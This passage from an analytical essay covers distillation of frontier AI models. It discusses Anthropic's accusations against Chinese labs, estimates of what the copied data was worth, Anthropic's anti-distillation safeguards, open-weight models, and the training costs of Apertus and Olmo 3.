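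None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 had responded publicly when Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* appeared. China's Ministry of Commerce has replied on the industry's behalf, calling the American claims groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

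The ministry has a point about American developers, who, according to Mint, commonly use the same methods to train cheap models that are not at the frontier. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its model Inkling (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). The legal difference is permission, since Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train rival models on Claude's answers, but a developer saves the same amount of money with or without it.

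### How much the copying was worth

Lambert assessed the February figures soon after Anthropic published them. He helped build Olmo 3, an open model that was also trained on other models' outputs, so he has firsthand experience of the practice and some stake in its reputation. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. He wrote that this could meaningfully improve a model, but he doubted it was crucial, because training on another model's answers is hard to do well and sometimes makes the trained model worse.

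The September figures weaken part of that assessment. DeepSeek's alleged use in two weeks of July was 80 times the total that Lambert had dismissed. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as he assumed, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, up to a quarter as much text as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The useful part must be smaller, since long coding sessions resend much of the same text.

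The question matters most for Kimi K3. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi writes that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the model's story but "nothing close to the whole story". K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model so far, and he thinks this size, which Moonshot had to pay for itself, explains many of its gains.

The counted exchanges can't have contributed to DeepSeek-V3 or R1, because DeepSeek had trained both before the reported campaigns began. According to an article in Just Security, the February disclosures made it clear that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of later models, but most of V3's compute savings came from its mixture-of-experts design. How much OpenAI's models contributed to V3's abilities is unknown.

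Distillation may also have inflated the measured rates at which a fixed capability gets cheaper. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, lists it among the techniques that could let models reach certain capabilities with much less compute. But some of the studies he reviewed tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast rates. Catching up would therefore probably stay fairly cheap without distillation, although a study can't exclude a distilled model if its developer hides that it was distilled.

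The evidence that these campaigns had large-scale access to leaders' models is much better than the evidence for how many months that access saved. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. A controlled experiment would train the same large model twice, once with a leader's outputs and once without, but no one has published such a comparison.

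### Closing off access

Leaders can make copying harder by hiding a model's reasoning or showing only a summary of it, verifying customers' identities, watching for request patterns that suggest extraction, and banning the accounts responsible. Anthropic concentrates on protecting Claude's reasoning because it considers reasoning transcripts the most valuable data for distillation, according to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

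On October 12, Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extract by 90 to 99 percent, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The estimate comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company admits it doesn't know how long the protection will last, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out. Anthropic says the safeguards have also led it to turn away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and some legitimate developers had to change their software.

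These measures can restrict a follower to learning from older or weaker models. Anthropic says Z.ai first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because of the safeguards and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic has seen no attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. A leader can therefore protect a model completely by not selling it, but then the model earns much less.

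Lambert thinks that fully preventing distillation is nearly impossible while companies sell access to their best models, and that limits on chips would have a much larger effect. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, is more optimistic. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time.

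When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's February post. This supports the idea that distillers depend on the leaders' continued progress, because a follower that had already learned most of what it needed would have had less reason to hurry.

If the October safeguards hold, they should provide a useful test of whether copied reasoning is essential to the Chinese developers. If it is, the models these developers train from late 2026 onwards should fall further behind, even if their compute keeps growing as before. Kimi K3.1 Pro is not a conclusive test, because Moonshot released it only eleven days after Anthropic's announcement.

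### Starting from someone else's model

Open weights remove the cost of pretraining. A developer who downloads V3's base model and repeats only the work that turned it into R1 would pay about $0.3 million instead of $5.9 million, provided the method works on the first attempt.

A new developer can easily improve on an open model by training it further, but whether it can pass the leader depends on how far behind the open model is. If the leader has used 100 units of effective compute, the open model has used 20 and the new developer adds 2, ordinary further training brings the total to about 22. The new developer passes the leader only if it finds an unusually productive kind of training, as reinforcement learning was in early 2025, or if the leader publishes its own best model.

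Open weights are also the most durable kind of help, because nobody can undo their release. If every leading developer went out of business, the published models would still work, and other developers could keep improving them.

### Two models from public and nonprofit developers

Two models from 2025 give some idea of what a developer can build on a modest budget when it isn't trying to lead. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September, and Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November. Both developers published their training data and methods as well as the weights. The compute figures in the table are estimates based on the usual rule of thumb, and the cost figures are based on the price per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3. Neither developer paid these sums, and chips and utilisation differed.

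| Model | Parameters used per token | Training text | Training compute | Cost at V3's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $5.6M |
| Apertus 70B (September 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About $11M |
| Olmo 3 32B (November 2025) | 32 billion | About 6 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About $2M |

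Apertus used almost twice as much compute as V3 and came out nine months later, but it was weaker. On general language tests, its pretrained version scored about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was 14 months old and had not been at the frontier even when it was released. V3 had beaten the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

The Swiss developers had other aims. About 40 percent of their text was in languages other than English, and they left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. Their model activates every parameter on every token, and its first version was not a reasoning model. So the compute needed for a given ability may fall several-fold a year for the best followers but more slowly for others, because a developer has to adopt the new methods to benefit from them, and some conflict with what it wants from the model.

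Ten months after R1, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ai2's Olmo 3 scored about 77 percent on AIME 2024, close to R1's 79.8, with roughly a third of V3's training compute. But many of the reasoning examples in Olmo 3's post-training came from R1 itself and from an open model by Alibaba, so it came close to R1 partly by training on R1's outputs.

Ai2 also depended on donated computing. Interconnects says the project produced synthetic data using millions of chip-hours on Frontier, an American government supercomputer, and free cloud credits. Ai2 had neither the chips nor the cash to do this alone. The $2 million figure for the final run is therefore a poor guide to what another nonprofit would need to repeat the project.

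Olmo 3 was not a frontier model either. Ai2 compared it mainly with open models of similar size, such as Alibaba's seven-month-old Qwen3-32B, and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro two days before Olmo 3 came out. Reasoning traces also transfer best in mathematics, so a near-tie with R1 there doesn't imply a near-tie in recalling facts or repairing software.

### When a fixed ability is enough

A developer with a fixed budget can eventually train a model to match any ability that leaders have already reached. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $10 million in about two years. If it falls tenfold a year, this takes one year. A public project may need longer, judging by Apertus.

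For many purposes the delay doesn't matter. A hospital that summarises patients' notes on its own computers needs a certain level of accuracy, and its model stays just as accurate when a better one appears elsewhere. Such an organisation will rarely need to train a model, because it can download one. Those who pay for training usually have other reasons. A government may want good coverage of its own languages or data that meets its laws, and researchers may want to know exactly what a model learned from. Apertus and Olmo 3 serve these purposes however far they are from the frontier.

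The required level can rise, though, when other people's models improve. A bank's fraud detector has to cope with the models criminals are using now. If a software company's competitors write code with the newest systems, last year's assistant may no longer keep its costs competitive. For these users, a cheap model that stays the same loses value, so they depend on leaders or on followers that keep catching up.

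A developer that wants an ability nobody has reached yet also has no substitute for the leaders' help. It can still use published methods and open weights, but it has no proof that the goal is possible and no teacher model to copy. In the example of the ten methods, it would again spend $155 million for each success instead of $10 million.
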